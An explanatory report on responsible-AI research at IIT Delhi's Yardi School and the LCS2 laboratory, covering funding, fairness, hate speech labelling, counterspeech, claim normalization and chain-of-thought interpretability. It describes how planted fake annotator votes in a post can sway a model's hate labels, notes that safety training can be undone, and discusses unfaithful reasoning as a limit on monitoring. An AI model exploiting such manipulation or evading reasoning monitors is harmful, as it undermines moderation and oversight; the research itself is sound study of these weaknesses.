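# Responsible and trustworthy AI research at IIT Delhi's Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence

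## The school, its faculty and its research on ethical AI

The Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence is a teaching and research unit of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi (IIT Delhi), a public engineering university in New Delhi. It opened in September 2020 as the institute's sixth school and covers artificial intelligence, machine learning and data science, along with their uses in fields such as healthcare, materials science, robotics and weather prediction. Most of its professors came from other IIT Delhi departments, where many still hold their main post. Some work on problems usually called "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI, such as online hate speech, language models that give wrong answers, and image classifiers that fail in bad weather. The best known of them is Tanmoy Chakraborty, an electrical engineering professor who leads the Laboratory for Computational Social Systems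 (LCS2).

A few terms recur in this research. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text and can then answer questions and follow instructions. Fairness means that a system does not treat people worse because of an attribute such as gender or race. Explainability is how well a person can find out why a system gave a particular output. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from the data it learned from, for example because of rain or deliberate tampering. Privacy here means that outsiders cannot recover personal information from a system or its underlying data.

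### Money and people

The school's founding head was Mausam, a specialist in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) who goes by a single name. Six months after the formal launch, he told Srivastava (2022), in *The School of Artificial Intelligence (ScAI)*, that 20 million rupees from an alumnus, Arun Duggal, had got the school started. Google also gave seed money. Mausam was still looking for a "named sponsor" then, and found one in Anant Yardi, a 1968 graduate and founder of the property software company Yardi Systems, who gave $10 million in November 2021. The institute's director called it the largest gift from alumni since IIT Delhi began asking them for donations, The Hindu reported in *IIT Delhi alumnus gifts $10 million to alma mater*.

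In March 2026 Yardi pledged a further Rs 75 crore, bringing the total to Rs 150 crore. A significant portion of this goes to the school, and another part pays for campus housing and a new academic building (IIT Delhi, 2026). A second alumnus, the chip entrepreneur Rajiv Khemani, has committed $500,000 for a chair, five fellowships for young faculty and other expenses (IIT Delhi, *Rajiv Khemani Chair for School of AI*). The Indian government's National Supercomputing Mission granted Rs 120 crore for a computing cluster, which the school planned to build from 50 Nvidia machines with eight graphics processors each.

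Companies have also funded the school. It houses Wipro's centre of excellence on generative AI, which The Siasat Daily's *Wipro launches centre of excellence on generative AI at IIT Delhi* describes as part of the IT firm's $1 billion commitment to AI. The newest arrangement, announced by IIT Delhi on November 6, 2026, is with Walmart Global Tech, the retailer's technology arm. It is worth roughly Rs 9 crore over four years, including about Rs 2.3 crore for the current financial year, and covers research, student fellowships, faculty development and teacher training. Makhana Mornings' *IIT Delhi and Walmart Global Tech plan ₹9 crore AI initiative* (2026) notes that the institute has not confirmed paying out either sum and has not yet announced how many fellowships there will be.

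An undated brochure from the Yardi School of Artificial Intelligence, probably from about 2023 because it mentions awards up to 2022, lists 48 faculty members from 13 departments. Of these, 15 were joint faculty, who shared their time between the school and a department, and 33 were associate faculty, whose main post was elsewhere. The brochure also lists four adjunct professors, three of them from the research arms of IBM, Google and Microsoft. The most recent official figure, from IIT Delhi's statement of March 2026, is "over 40" faculty members from multiple departments.

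The school may be starting to rely less on faculty from other departments. Sumeet Agarwal, one of the 15 joint faculty in the brochure, now lists the Yardi School as his post and electrical engineering as a "previous appointment" on the page of IIT Delhi's Learning and Information in Networked Complex Systems (LINCS) Group. Still, the school draws so heavily on other departments that it has limited say over what its members study. It can influence them a little by paying for conference travel and open-access publishing and by offering in-house grants to groups that want to work together on large problems. But an associate's research normally grows out of a home-department laboratory that has its own students and sponsors.

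### What the school lists under ethical AI

The school's brochure lists fifteen research areas. One is "Ethical AI", which has three professors: Abhijnan Chakraborty, a computer scientist who studies social computing; Chetan Arora, who works on computer vision; and Arpan Kumar Kar, who works on social media analytics and information management. They say that most AI systems learn from past human decisions and therefore pick up any discrimination in them, and that a system can do badly for some groups while its average performance looks fine. The proposed remedies are fairly modest. The school wants more representative training data for facial recognition, and it is collecting text and speech in as many languages as possible for language technology. It also mentions algorithms that treat the different parties on an e-commerce platform fairly.

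The school also lists fairness under machine learning, where it commits to a definition. One common fairness rule applies to models that sort people into a positive class (gets the loan) and a negative class (does not). It requires the probability of a positive prediction, P(positive | A = a), to be the same for every value a of an attribute A, such as gender. The school calls this an absolute notion and prefers what it calls data-driven fairness, which compares each group's share of positives in the model's predictions with its share in the training data. If 40% of men and 20% of women in the training data got the loan, the absolute rule still requires the model to approve men and women at equal rates. Under the data-driven rule, a model that approves 40% of men and 20% of women passes, while one that widens the gap to 50% and 10% fails.

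The data-driven definition of fairness usefully separates the unfairness a learning algorithm adds from the unfairness already in the data, since an engineer can do more about the former. The group also studies how that added unfairness depends on imbalances in the data, for example when positive cases are rare overall or within one group. But the definition conflicts with the concern behind the Ethical AI programme. If a bank turned women down out of prejudice for twenty years, a model that accurately reproduces its decisions is fair by this standard, yet it is the kind of model the three Ethical AI professors warn about. The school does not resolve this conflict. It lists nine professors under machine learning as a whole, including Parag Singla, Sayan Ranu, Srikanta Bedathur and Mausam, without specifying who works on fairness.

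The work on the reliability of vision systems is more concrete and more recognisable as AI safety research. It is done by the computer vision group of Arora, Jayadeva, Rijurekha Sen and Manan Suri. Vision models do best on the kind of data they were trained on and often fail without warning on anything else. A collision detector that works well in sunshine, for example, may miss a car in fog or at night. The group builds models that are more reliable when conditions change. Some conditions will always be unfamiliar, so it also works on getting a model "to know when it does not know" and hand control back to a human operator when it has no sound basis for a decision. The group also studies adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a model misread an image by adding crafted noise too faint for a person to see. It designs both new attacks and defences.

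Misinformation detection comes under "Social Media and Security", with Kar, Bedathur, Singla and Maya Ramanath. This is the thinnest of the four strands, at least in the brochure. Misinformation detection, moderation and the detection of violating content appear only as headings. The research described is about how discussion of elections, disasters and new laws spreads through social networks, and the accompanying success story is about financial forecasting. The brochure gives the impression that IIT Delhi does little work on harmful content, which is no longer true, because the person who does most of that work is missing from the list of 48.

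This work is a small part of a general AI school, whose other areas include materials discovery, cement and drug manufacturing, monsoon forecasting, compilers and robotics. Mausam told Srivastava that the school's five main applied themes were healthcare, industry, multilingual AI, physically grounded AI and materials. He did not list ethics or safety, but mentioned the ethics of AI as one specialty of the institute's core researchers. IIT Delhi's statement of March 2026 describes the school's mission in nearly the same terms as the brochure, again without reference to safety. The Yardi School is therefore not a dedicated AI safety institute. IIT Madras, its sister institute in Chennai, has a dedicated unit, the Centre for Responsible AI, within its own AI school. In December 2025 IIT Madras (2025) announced a two-day conclave there on "Safe and Trusted AI".

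Arora became head of the Yardi School on September 1, 2026, for a two-year term, according to Gupta (2026) in *IIT Delhi appoints new physics dept head, deans amid protests*. Someone from the Ethical AI list now leads the school, but it is too early to tell whether this will change its priorities.

### Tanmoy Chakraborty and LCS2

Tanmoy Chakraborty received his doctorate from IIT Kharagpur in 2015 and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland. From May 2017 he taught computer science at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Delhi (IIIT Delhi), where he also headed the Infosys Centre for AI. He became an associate professor of electrical engineering at IIT Delhi in September 2022 and is also an associate faculty member of the Yardi School. He says his current research is mainly on "frugal" language models, which need little computing power, and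 covers how they reason, how to tie their answers to known facts, and how to edit what they have learned. He applies them to mental health and to what he calls cyber-informatics. His speaker biography from the ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, also lists explainable models and harmful content on social media.

LCS2, the laboratory he founded, works on the same subjects. Its home page lists its fields as natural language processing, social computing (the study of how people behave and interact online) and graph mining (finding patterns in networks). One of its projects, Parmanu, compresses language models so that they run on everyday hardware. Much of the laboratory's published work from late 2025 and early 2026 is on ordinary language technology, including personalized summaries, scaling laws and the automatic construction of taxonomies. Its research on hate speech,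 misinformation and how language models reason bears most directly on trustworthy AI.

The laboratory also works on mental health, and its Manashi project develops multilingual AI tools to support clinicians. On January 28, 2026, LCS2 announced that Chakraborty had received a mental health grant from OpenAI. In February, the journal *JMIR Formative Research* accepted the laboratory's paper on a mental health screening app.

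OpenAI had opened the programme on December 1, 2025, with up to $2 million for researchers outside the company, and received more than 1,000 entries. In its call, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI asked for datasets, evaluations and scoring guides, or for findings it could use in its own safety work. Its examples included descriptions of how symptoms appear in a particular culture and research on slang that automatic classifiers may miss. The laboratory builds multilingual tools for Indian clinicians, which makes it an obvious candidate for such work. But OpenAI did not list the winners in its announcement, and the laboratory's notice gives neither a sum nor a project title, so it is hard to say what the money is for.

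The programme's individual grants ran from $5,000 to $100,000. In a 2025 commentary on UC Riverside's website, scientists who study developmental psychology and AI compared this with the US National Institute of Mental Health's median project grant of $642,918 in 2024, and called the programme a "fig leaf". They argued that good research on psychological harm takes a series of studies with large samples, access to patients and a safety net for participants at risk. This is a strong objection to expecting the programme to establish whether chatbots harm people. It is weaker against a project that produces a dataset or a test, which a computer science laboratory in Delhi could plausibly finish for $100,000 or less. The critics also complained that companies accused of causing harm like to recruit credible scientists, an objection that applies whatever the size of the grant.

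### Which institution a paper belongs to

IIT Delhi and IIIT Delhi are separate institutions, and LCS2 has been based at both. In July 2022 the laboratory's home page still placed it at IIIT Delhi, led jointly by Chakraborty and Md. Shad Akhtar. Two years later LCS2 described itself as a "multi-institute research group" with the same two leaders. Its current home page lists Chakraborty as the sole leader, at IIT Delhi. The laboratory's name on a paper therefore does not show where the work took place.

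Research is best credited to the institution where the researchers worked when they did it. Chakraborty's work before September 2022, including some of the hate speech papers that made the laboratory known, is therefore IIIT Delhi research and counts as background to his later work. Papers from the months around the move are harder to assign because research often appears a year after it is finished, so their printed affiliations are a better guide than their dates. Later papers with authors at both institutions belong to both. Where an IIT Delhi author is an associate of the Yardi School, the school shares the credit through that membership, though this is a weaker claim than if it had planned or paid for the research.

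The same rule applies to Abhijnan Chakraborty, who is listed first under Ethical AI in the brochure and is easily confused with his namesake. Of the three, only he listed "Ethical AI" among his specialties. He describes his method as collecting large amounts of data from online systems, looking for signs that something is wrong, and then designing mechanisms to reduce the damage. He was an assistant professor of computer science at IIT Delhi with an additional affiliation to the school. He now works at IIT Kharagpur, where he leads a Responsible AI Lab and heads a Max Planck partner group on the same subject. The fairness research he did in Delhi counts as IIT Delhi's work, and anything he has started since counts as Kharagpur's.

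## Hate speech, counterspeech and fact-checking

LCS2 was already building systems to detect harmful memes in 2021, before Chakraborty moved from IIIT Delhi. Since the move, it has published research on three tasks that moderators and fact-checkers do by hand: deciding whether a post is hateful, replying to it, and identifying which claim in it to check. Most of the experiments used language models released between 2022 and 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the difficulties the experiments exposed are less so.

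### How a hint changes a hate speech label

People disagree about what counts as hateful, partly because of where they live and who they are. A platform that uses a language model to label posts might therefore tell the model whose view to take. *Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of doing this on two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's open model FlanT5-XXL. It uses six datasets of posts with human labels, two in English and one each in Arabic, French, German and Hindi.

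The plain prompt gave the model a post and asked whether it was hateful. The other prompts put one sentence about a place, a person or a vote before the post. The main measure was Cohen's kappa, the agreement between the model's labels and the human labels after correcting for chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The place hint said that the statement "was made in" a particular country. For one English dataset, annotators in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore had labelled the same posts, so the researchers could compare each model's labels with those of people from the country in the hint. The hint brought FlanT5-XXL's labels closer to those of annotators in all five countries, especially South Africa. GPT-3.5's labels remained closer to those from the three Western countries than to those from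 South Africa and Singapore. For the other languages, the hint named the language of the post. Although this was already evident from the text, the hint raised GPT-3.5's kappa from 0.24 to 0.37 on Hindi posts and from 0.58 to 0.66 on Arabic posts when the prompts were in English. When the whole prompt was in Hindi, kappa was 0.02 without the hint and 0.03 with it, so an Indian platform would have gained almost nothing from prompting GPT-3.5 in its users' own language.

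One kind of persona hint told the model to assume it was a person of a given gender, ethnicity, religion, political leaning or level of education. GPT-3.5 labelled 46% of the posts hateful as a man, 54% as a woman and 58% as a non-binary person. The other kind told the model that such a person had already labelled the post. The reported label could then outweigh the person's identity. FlanT5-XXL labelled almost no posts hateful when told that someone had found them non-hateful, whoever that person was.

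GPT-3.5's labels did vary with the person described in the prompt, including by caste. When an English prompt reported that a lower-caste person had found a Hindi post hateful, the model called 77% of posts hateful, against 53% for an upper-caste person. When the reported label was "non-hateful", it called 1% of posts hateful for a lower-caste person and 19% for an upper-caste person. In both cases, the model followed the lower-caste person's label more often. This could look like respect for the people whom casteist posts hurt, but it could equally be a stereotype about them. It is unclear which, because no dataset recorded how lower-caste annotators had labelled these posts. Masud and colleagues therefore warn against using a model with a persona as a cheap substitute for annotators from that group.

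The last hint was a made-up vote. It said that some percentage of annotators had labelled the post hateful or, in a second version, non-hateful. Without any hint, FlanT5-XXL called 56% of the posts hateful on average, across 100 settings of the model's randomness. With the hints, the average share moved as follows:

| Percentage in the hint | Hint says "hateful" | Hint says "non-hateful" |
|---|---|---|
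| 0% | 44.5% | 77% |
| 25% | 67% | 56% |
| 50% | 72% | 57% |
| 75% | 79% | 44% |
| 100% | 81% | 11% |

The model's labels broadly followed the annotators' votes, but it handled the percentages inconsistently. If every annotator chose one of the two labels, "0% said hateful" and "100% said non-hateful" describe the same vote, yet the model labelled 44.5% of posts hateful with the first wording and 11% with the second. A hint that only a quarter of annotators had found the post hateful should count as evidence against that label, but it raised the share of posts labelled hateful from 56% to 67%.

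This sensitivity is attractive to platforms because one added sentence would let the model take user reports into account without retraining. Attackers could also exploit it. A group of accounts could report a harmless post in bulk, and the author of a hateful post could write in it that all annotators had found it harmless. The damage could be large, since people had labelled about 43% of these posts hateful, and a model that flags 11% must miss at least three-quarters of them. The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the danger, because the researchers attached the same invented number to every post and never tested whether real votes would make the labels more accurate. They advised leaving such numbers out of prompts unless someone has checked them, and masking any that a post's author has put in.

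### Training a model to reply

Counterspeech means replying to a hateful post to challenge it instead of removing it. It avoids censorship, but writing it by hand is slow and unpleasant, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CoARL, a system that writes a positive, informative, questioning or denouncing reply, depending on the chosen intent. The company Logically funded the work, and one of its employees was a co-author.

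An invented post reads: "Students from other states have ruined this neighbourhood. They're all noisy and dirty." An informative reply might be: "The rubbish started piling up when the city cut collections to once a week, and that affects every street, including those with no students." A questioning reply might be: "All of them? How many have you actually met, and are the local students any quieter?" A language model may invent the facts in an informative reply, and if the city never cut collections, the poster can easily rebut it. The questioning reply needs no facts, but it can easily sound like a taunt.

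To teach a model the difference, the team compiled 3,488 hateful statements with four replies each, one per intent, for 13,952 replies in total. They dropped humour, which was in an earlier version of the dataset, because jokes were often vague or offensive. They also asked for longer replies, and the average length rose from about 26 to 41 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Training then had three phases. The first taught the model, FlanT5-XXL, to explain hateful posts, because these are often a single sentence that implies more than it states. The model learned seven tasks from an existing collection of offensive statements with written explanations. The tasks included naming the group under attack, stating the implied stereotype and describing how the targets might feel. This phase used instruction tuning, in which each training example begins with an instruction, such as to explain the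 statement's implied meaning, and the model learns to produce the right answer.

In the second phase, the model learned to write the replies. The researchers froze everything it had learned so far and trained only a small add-on, so that it could learn the new task without losing what it had learned about hateful posts. The add-on consists of pairs of thin tables of numbers, B and A, whose product is added to one of the model's much larger tables, W, to give W + BA. The instruction specifies the intent that the reply should have.

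The third phase was reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which the model writes replies, other AI systems score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The "AI feedback" was fairly modest here. It came from three small classifiers, each trained for one judgement. The first gives a stance score PC, from −1 if the reply opposes the hateful post to 1 if it supports it. The second scores the quality of the argument, AQ, and the third its toxicity, T, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their average once all three point the same way:

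r = ⅓ × [(1 − PC)/2 + AQ + (1 − T)]

For example, a calm reply with PC = −0.6, AQ = 0.8 and T = 0.1 would get a reward of (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.83. An equally well-argued insult with PC = −0.9 and T = 0.7 would get only about 0.68, even though it opposes the post more strongly. A penalty for drifting too far from the second-phase model discourages odd text that the classifiers happen to score highly.

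Hengle and colleagues reported average gains of about 3 points in matching the intent and 4 points in argument quality over earlier systems. Reinforcement learning contributed little to either gain. Its clearest effect was to reduce toxicity from 0.101 to 0.067, but this result is partly circular because the toxicity classifier came from the same software library in both the reward and the final test.

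GPT-3.5 scored better than CoARL on automatic measures of argument quality (about 0.90 against 0.82) and toxicity (about 0.04 against 0.07). But 35 evaluators from language technology and social science preferred CoARL's replies on every criterion. CoARL won 62% of the comparisons on how convincing the argument was and 74% on matching the intent. Either the human ratings or the classifier scores were therefore a poor measure of argument quality, and the classifiers were also used in training CoARL.

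### Scoring a reply without a model answer

The usual way to score generated text is to count the words it shares with a reference answer that a person has written. For counterspeech this makes little sense, because two good replies to the same post may have hardly a word in common. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) therefore built *CSEval*, a collection of 7,926 machine-written replies with expert ratings on four separate qualities:

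- relevance: does the reply address what the hateful post is about?
- coherence: does it make a specific, logical argument against the prejudice?
- aggressiveness: how hostile is it? (lower is better)
- suitableness: could someone post it without editing?

The first three are scored from 1 to 5, and suitableness from 1 to 3. The five raters had all published or written a thesis on hate speech or counterspeech. Their agreement was 0.47 in the first round and 0.68 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about suitableness.

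The paper also introduced an automatic judge, Auto-CSEval. A language model receives the hateful post, the reply, a definition of one quality and a list of steps for scoring that quality, but no reference answer. The model drafts several versions of the steps from examples that the experts have scored, and the researchers keep those whose scores best match the experts' ratings. They then show the model the three replies where its scores were furthest from the experts' and have it revise the steps.

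They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the judge and the experts rank the replies in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation was 0.69 for relevance, 0.60 for coherence, 0.57 for suitableness and 0.45 for aggressiveness. The average was 0.58, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4 without scoring steps and 0.15 for ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap. The method was much better than measuring word overlap but still far from replacing the experts. The results also depended heavily on the model. With the open model Mistral, the average was 0.34, no better than with an existing prompting method.

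An outside test in November 2026 was much less favourable. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open models on the human-written replies in CSEval, which the experts had also rated. They measured agreement using kappa, which requires models to match the experts' scores, not just their ranking. The best result for single replies was 0.19, and on suitableness no model did better than random scoring. When the models had to pick the better of two replies to the same post, two of them agreed with each other on coherence at 0.76, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts. A panel of models checking one another would therefore have seemed more reliable than it was.

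This does not refute the GPT-4 result, since Alali and colleagues left out closed models and did not use the calibrated scoring steps. Their data also show that, in CSEval, the experts gave 1,324 of 1,397 human-written replies only 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, and gave just 151 of 1,386 the top mark for suitableness. Older measures treat these replies as the right answers. The raters may have been strict, but the replies came from the earlier dataset that the laboratory itself had criticised for being too brief. Close agreement is also harder to get when nearly all scores are bunched at the bottom.

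### Does counterspeech work?

*Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 computer science papers on counterspeech and found that the field had drifted away from the people it is meant to help. In early projects, staff of non-governmental organisations wrote or corrected the counterspeech. Close to half of the later projects reused existing data, and two-thirds of those drew on a single family of datasets called CONAN. In 26 of the 74 papers, the researchers themselves or other academics did the annotation or evaluation.

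The criticism applies to LCS2. The hateful posts in its first counterspeech dataset came from the CONAN family, and academics wrote the new replies. Dinkar and colleagues also name the laboratory's 2024 paper among those that use "expert" to mean someone who knows computer science or linguistics. CSEval's five raters were all aged 20 to 30, and four were men. This narrow mix may matter little for rating relevance, which a careful outsider can judge, but it matters a good deal for suitableness, because members of the targeted group have to live with whatever the reply provokes. The review acknowledges that researchers often lack the money and contacts to work with such groups, but the reviewers themselves worked for nearly two years with five organisations that deal with online abuse of women.

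There is little evidence on real behaviour, and it is mixed. In one experiment that Alali and colleagues cite, Twitter users who had posted xenophobic messages were less likely to post hateful content in the four weeks after receiving empathetic replies. In a field experiment by Bär and colleagues, replies that a language model had tailored to the hateful post could make users more toxic, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts. This second result counts against CoARL's assumption that a more specific reply is better. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its method does not account for escalation after a reply.

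Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) studied tailoring more systematically in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They used Llama 2, an older open model, to generate replies to toxic comments from political communities on Reddit, and tested 36 ways of doing so. Some versions used the preceding messages in the thread, some used ten of the user's past comments or a summary of twenty, and some came from a model trained further on Reddit conversations. Crowdworkers rated replies as more persuasive than generic ones when the model had both the conversation and the user's history, but several other kinds of tailoring made replies worse. The crowdworkers were onlookers, so their ratings are not evidence that the toxic users themselves would change their minds.

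LCS2 has since worked on tailoring replies more closely. *Counterspeech the Ultimate Shield!*, presented at the 2025 ACL conference, conditions each reply on several attributes at once. Cima and colleagues describe the method as adapting replies to emotional tone through prefix learning, which usually means training a small set of numbers that are placed before the model's input to steer its output. This finer control is useful for experiments because a researcher can vary the tone and hold the rest fixed. But the field results suggest that it is more urgent to post some replies, with help from the people they are supposed to protect, and measure the effects.

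### Finding the claim to check

Before anyone can refute a misleading post, someone has to establish what it claims. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2023) introduced claim normalization, the task of turning a messy social media post into one short claim that a fact-checker can test. In one example, a rambling post about vitamin B12 that urges people to throw their supplements away becomes "Cyanocobalamin, the most common form of Vitamin B12, is toxic." This saves fact-checkers reading time and helps them notice when differently worded posts make the same claim, so they can judge how far it has spread.

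Professional fact-checkers had already written the claims in their published reviews, so the team did not have to pay anyone to write them. The team collected the claims through Google's Fact Check Explorer and a standard web format for fact-checks. Many of the posts had disappeared or contained only images or video, and the team kept only English text, which left 6,388 pairs of a post and a claim. Each of the 453 posts in the test set has two reference claims, because there is more than one good way to state a claim.

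The method, CACN, is a prompt that gives GPT-3 worked examples and a series of steps: find the central claim, consider whether anyone could verify it, how likely it is to be false and whether it is worth checking, and then write it out. Compared with ordinary prompts that used the same examples, this added a modest 2 to 3 points or so on measures of similarity in meaning. Smaller models that the team had trained on the dataset did well at matching the fact-checkers' words but worse at matching their meaning. The task has proved more durable than the GPT-3 prompt.

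The dataset has two weaknesses. It contains only posts that fact-checkers had chosen to review, so it cannot show whether a system would recognise a post with nothing to check. The fact-checkers' normalized claims are also sometimes stronger than the posts. One post says that aluminium from cooking foil can get into food and that raised aluminium levels "have been linked to" Alzheimer's disease. The normalized claim is that cooking in aluminium foil causes Alzheimer's. In another, advice to add a child to "one of" your credit cards becomes a claim about all credit cards. A system that learns to imitate this will sometimes produce a claim that is easier to refute than what the person wrote, and a "false" label on the original post would then be unfair.

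In 2025, the CheckThat! evaluation campaign made claim normalization a shared task, in which teams compete on the same data. One entry, *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), was inspired by CACN and added a retrieval step, which searches existing material before the language model writes anything. Looking for an earlier match first is sensible because viral claims tend to reappear in new wording.

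## How language models reason and how reliable their answers are

People who use language models to moderate posts need correct answers, and would like explanations that show how the model reached them. LCS2 has studied both since 2024. Its most detailed study examines a model's internal workings as it solves a puzzle step by step, and three others measure how well models handle facts about time, science and culture. The laboratory has also studied safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Joshi, Nandi and Chakraborty (2025) found that someone able to alter the model can undo this training.

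### Inside a model as it solves a puzzle

Language models often do better on multi-step problems if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The model generates these steps as it generates any other text, so they may not show how it found the answer. The computation happens in numbers that the reader never sees. Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) traced part of that computation in *How to think step-by-step*. Two of the four authors were at IIT Delhi and the other two were at IIT Bombay.

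They chose Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, as a compromise between toy models and very large ones. Much earlier work of this kind had studied toy models with one to three layers, which are easier to analyse but too small to write a useful chain of thought. In very large models, when researchers switch off one component, others tend to compensate, so the component can look unimportant when it isn't.

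The puzzles came from an existing dataset, PrOntoQA, and were about invented creatures such as lempuses, so a model could not answer from memorized facts, as it might if asked whether whales are warm-blooded. Models seem to store facts mainly in components called feed-forward blocks, so puzzles without real facts let the researchers concentrate on the components that move information around.

In the paper's main example, the model learns that tumpuses are bright, that lempuses are tumpuses and that Max is a lempus. It then has to say whether Max is bright. Six solved puzzles at the top of the prompt show it the format. Its solution has five sentences, and the researchers split each one into two subtasks, numbered from 0 to 9:

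| Sentence the model writes | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Max is a lempus. | 0: decide to start with "Max" | 1: copy "lempus" |
| Lempuses are tumpuses. | 2: decide to go on to "lempuses" | 3: copy "tumpuses" |
| Max is a tumpus. | 4: decide to return to "Max" | 5: infer "tumpus" |
| Tumpuses are bright. | 6: decide to go on to "tumpuses" | 7: copy "bright" |
| Max is bright. | 8: decide to return to "Max" | 9: infer "bright" |

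Subtask 5 is the real test of inference because the prompt contains no statement that Max is a tumpus. The model could get subtask 9 right by repeating the words "Max is bright" from the question.

### Attention heads and activation patching

For each word or piece of a word, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another. After the model has written "Max is a", for example, a head may give most of its weight to the earlier word "tumpuses" and add information from it to the current position, making "tumpus" a more likely next word. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

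Researchers use activation patching to find out which heads matter. Suppose a text says that John and Mary went to the park, and stops just before naming the person John passed the bottle to. The model should continue with "Mary", or with "Anne" if the text has that name instead. Researchers run both versions and copy one component's internal values from the Mary run into the Anne run. If the model then writes "Mary", that component carried the information about which name to write.

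For the puzzles, Dutta and colleagues replaced the output of all the heads at one position with averages taken from other puzzles, which spoiled the prediction. They then restored the heads one at a time. The closer a head brought the prediction back to the original, the more important it was. (For copying, they just measured how much weight each head gave to the word it should copy.)

The heads used for deciding, copying and inferring overlapped heavily, although the researchers had expected three separate groups. The heads that mattered for inference could handle all ten subtasks, plausibly because inference includes the other two skills. To get from Max to "tumpus", the model has to connect three words, pick the right one and copy it. Depending on the subtask, the researchers could switch off 475 to 663 of the 1,024 heads, and the model still correctly answered at least 88% of the questions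 it had got right when intact.

### The change around the 16th layer

The heads did different work in the two halves of the network. In the first half, they mostly linked related words. To show this, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict from the internal values for two words whether the puzzle linked them, ruled out a link or did neither. It did best on values from layers 10 to 15 and worse on later ones. The training and test puzzles used different invented words, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

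The researchers also translated each head's output directly into the word it made most likely. Early heads mostly favoured words that often follow one another in ordinary text. After the 16th layer, many more heads favoured words that followed one another in the puzzle. The heads that wrote the answer also appeared only from about this layer. Roughly, the first half of the model interpreted the puzzle and the second half produced the answer.

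### Three places to find the answer

The researchers then worked backwards from the heads that wrote the answer to find where each had got it. In one puzzle, Stella is an impus and impuses are jompuses. The model had copied out both facts and had to complete "Stella is" with "jompus". Four heads took the word from the original question, and four took it from the sentence the model had just written. These routes ran in parallel and supported the same answer.

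A third route drew on the solved examples at the top of the prompt. Some invented words appeared in both the examples and the new puzzle, and some attention heads took them from the examples instead of the puzzle. That is faulty reasoning even when the word is right, because the jompuses in an earlier puzzle have nothing to do with Stella in the new one. These heads were mainly in the first half of the network, and their number fell as the solution went on.

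The balance between routes depended on the subtask. The model had to use the question at the start, when it had written nothing, and again for subtasks 6 and 7, which bring in a new fact. The written steps mattered most for inference, especially subtask 5. The model therefore used its chain of thought, but not exclusively. How much each route contributed is unknown, because the researchers mapped the routes together and did not block them one by one.

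The results have other limits. Llama-2 7B solved only 35.9% of the fictional puzzles with every step correct, so the study describes how a model succeeds at a task it usually fails. The puzzles all followed one rigid template, and the researchers left out the feed-forward blocks, which would matter in any problem that needs real-world knowledge.

### Can people check a model by reading its reasoning?

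Suppose the model had mistakenly written that lempuses are rompuses. If it relied only on its written steps, it would conclude that Max is a rompus. If it also used the question, it might still correctly answer "tumpus". A more worrying case is when every step looks sound but the answer comes from something that isn't in the steps, such as a misleading example in the prompt. Because the written steps may be only one source of the answer, a chain of thought that looks sound doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

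This does not mean the steps are fake. In these puzzles, the question and the written steps contain the same facts, and a person solving one would look back at the question too. Researchers can change the steps to test whether they matter in practice.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this with three newer models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2 9B then gave a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error does not mainly explain the difference, since wrong numbers rarely led to a wrong answer in the school maths problems but did so 64.5% of the time in harder arithmetic.

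The inference from the Llama-2 study is therefore strongest for easy problems, where the model can get the answer without its steps, while on hard problems the steps have much more influence. Jia and Mu consider this a problem for monitoring, because the steps carry little information on easy problems and errors in hard ones spread before a monitor can intervene. This is serious for an automated system that acts at once, but less so for a person who reads the whole solution before using it, because the hard problems are the ones most worth checking. A correct answer after a planted error is also ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the error without writing the correction down.

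Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used activation patching on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model solve school maths problems with and without written steps, then copied the internal values at a single word from the run with steps into the run without. Without steps or patching, Llama got 8.7% of the problems right. With the best patch for each problem, it got 99.5% right, including nearly all of those where its written reasoning had led to a wrong answer.

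The 99.5% figure is a generous estimate of how often the model knew the answer all along. The researchers tried patches from every word and about half the layers, and counted a problem as solved if any patch worked. Many successful patches also made the model write out its reasoning after all, which gave it a second attempt at the problem. Still, the result shows that the written steps can go wrong while the model holds information that would help it answer correctly.

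Patches worked best at the 17th layer in Llama 3.1, close to where Dutta and colleagues had found a change in its predecessor. In Qwen they worked best at the last layer, so the change at the halfway point may be a feature of the Llama family more than of language models in general. The finding that many heads contribute has held up better. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) found that patching any single head in a very small Qwen model had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected set together moved the model towards the answers it gave with written steps.

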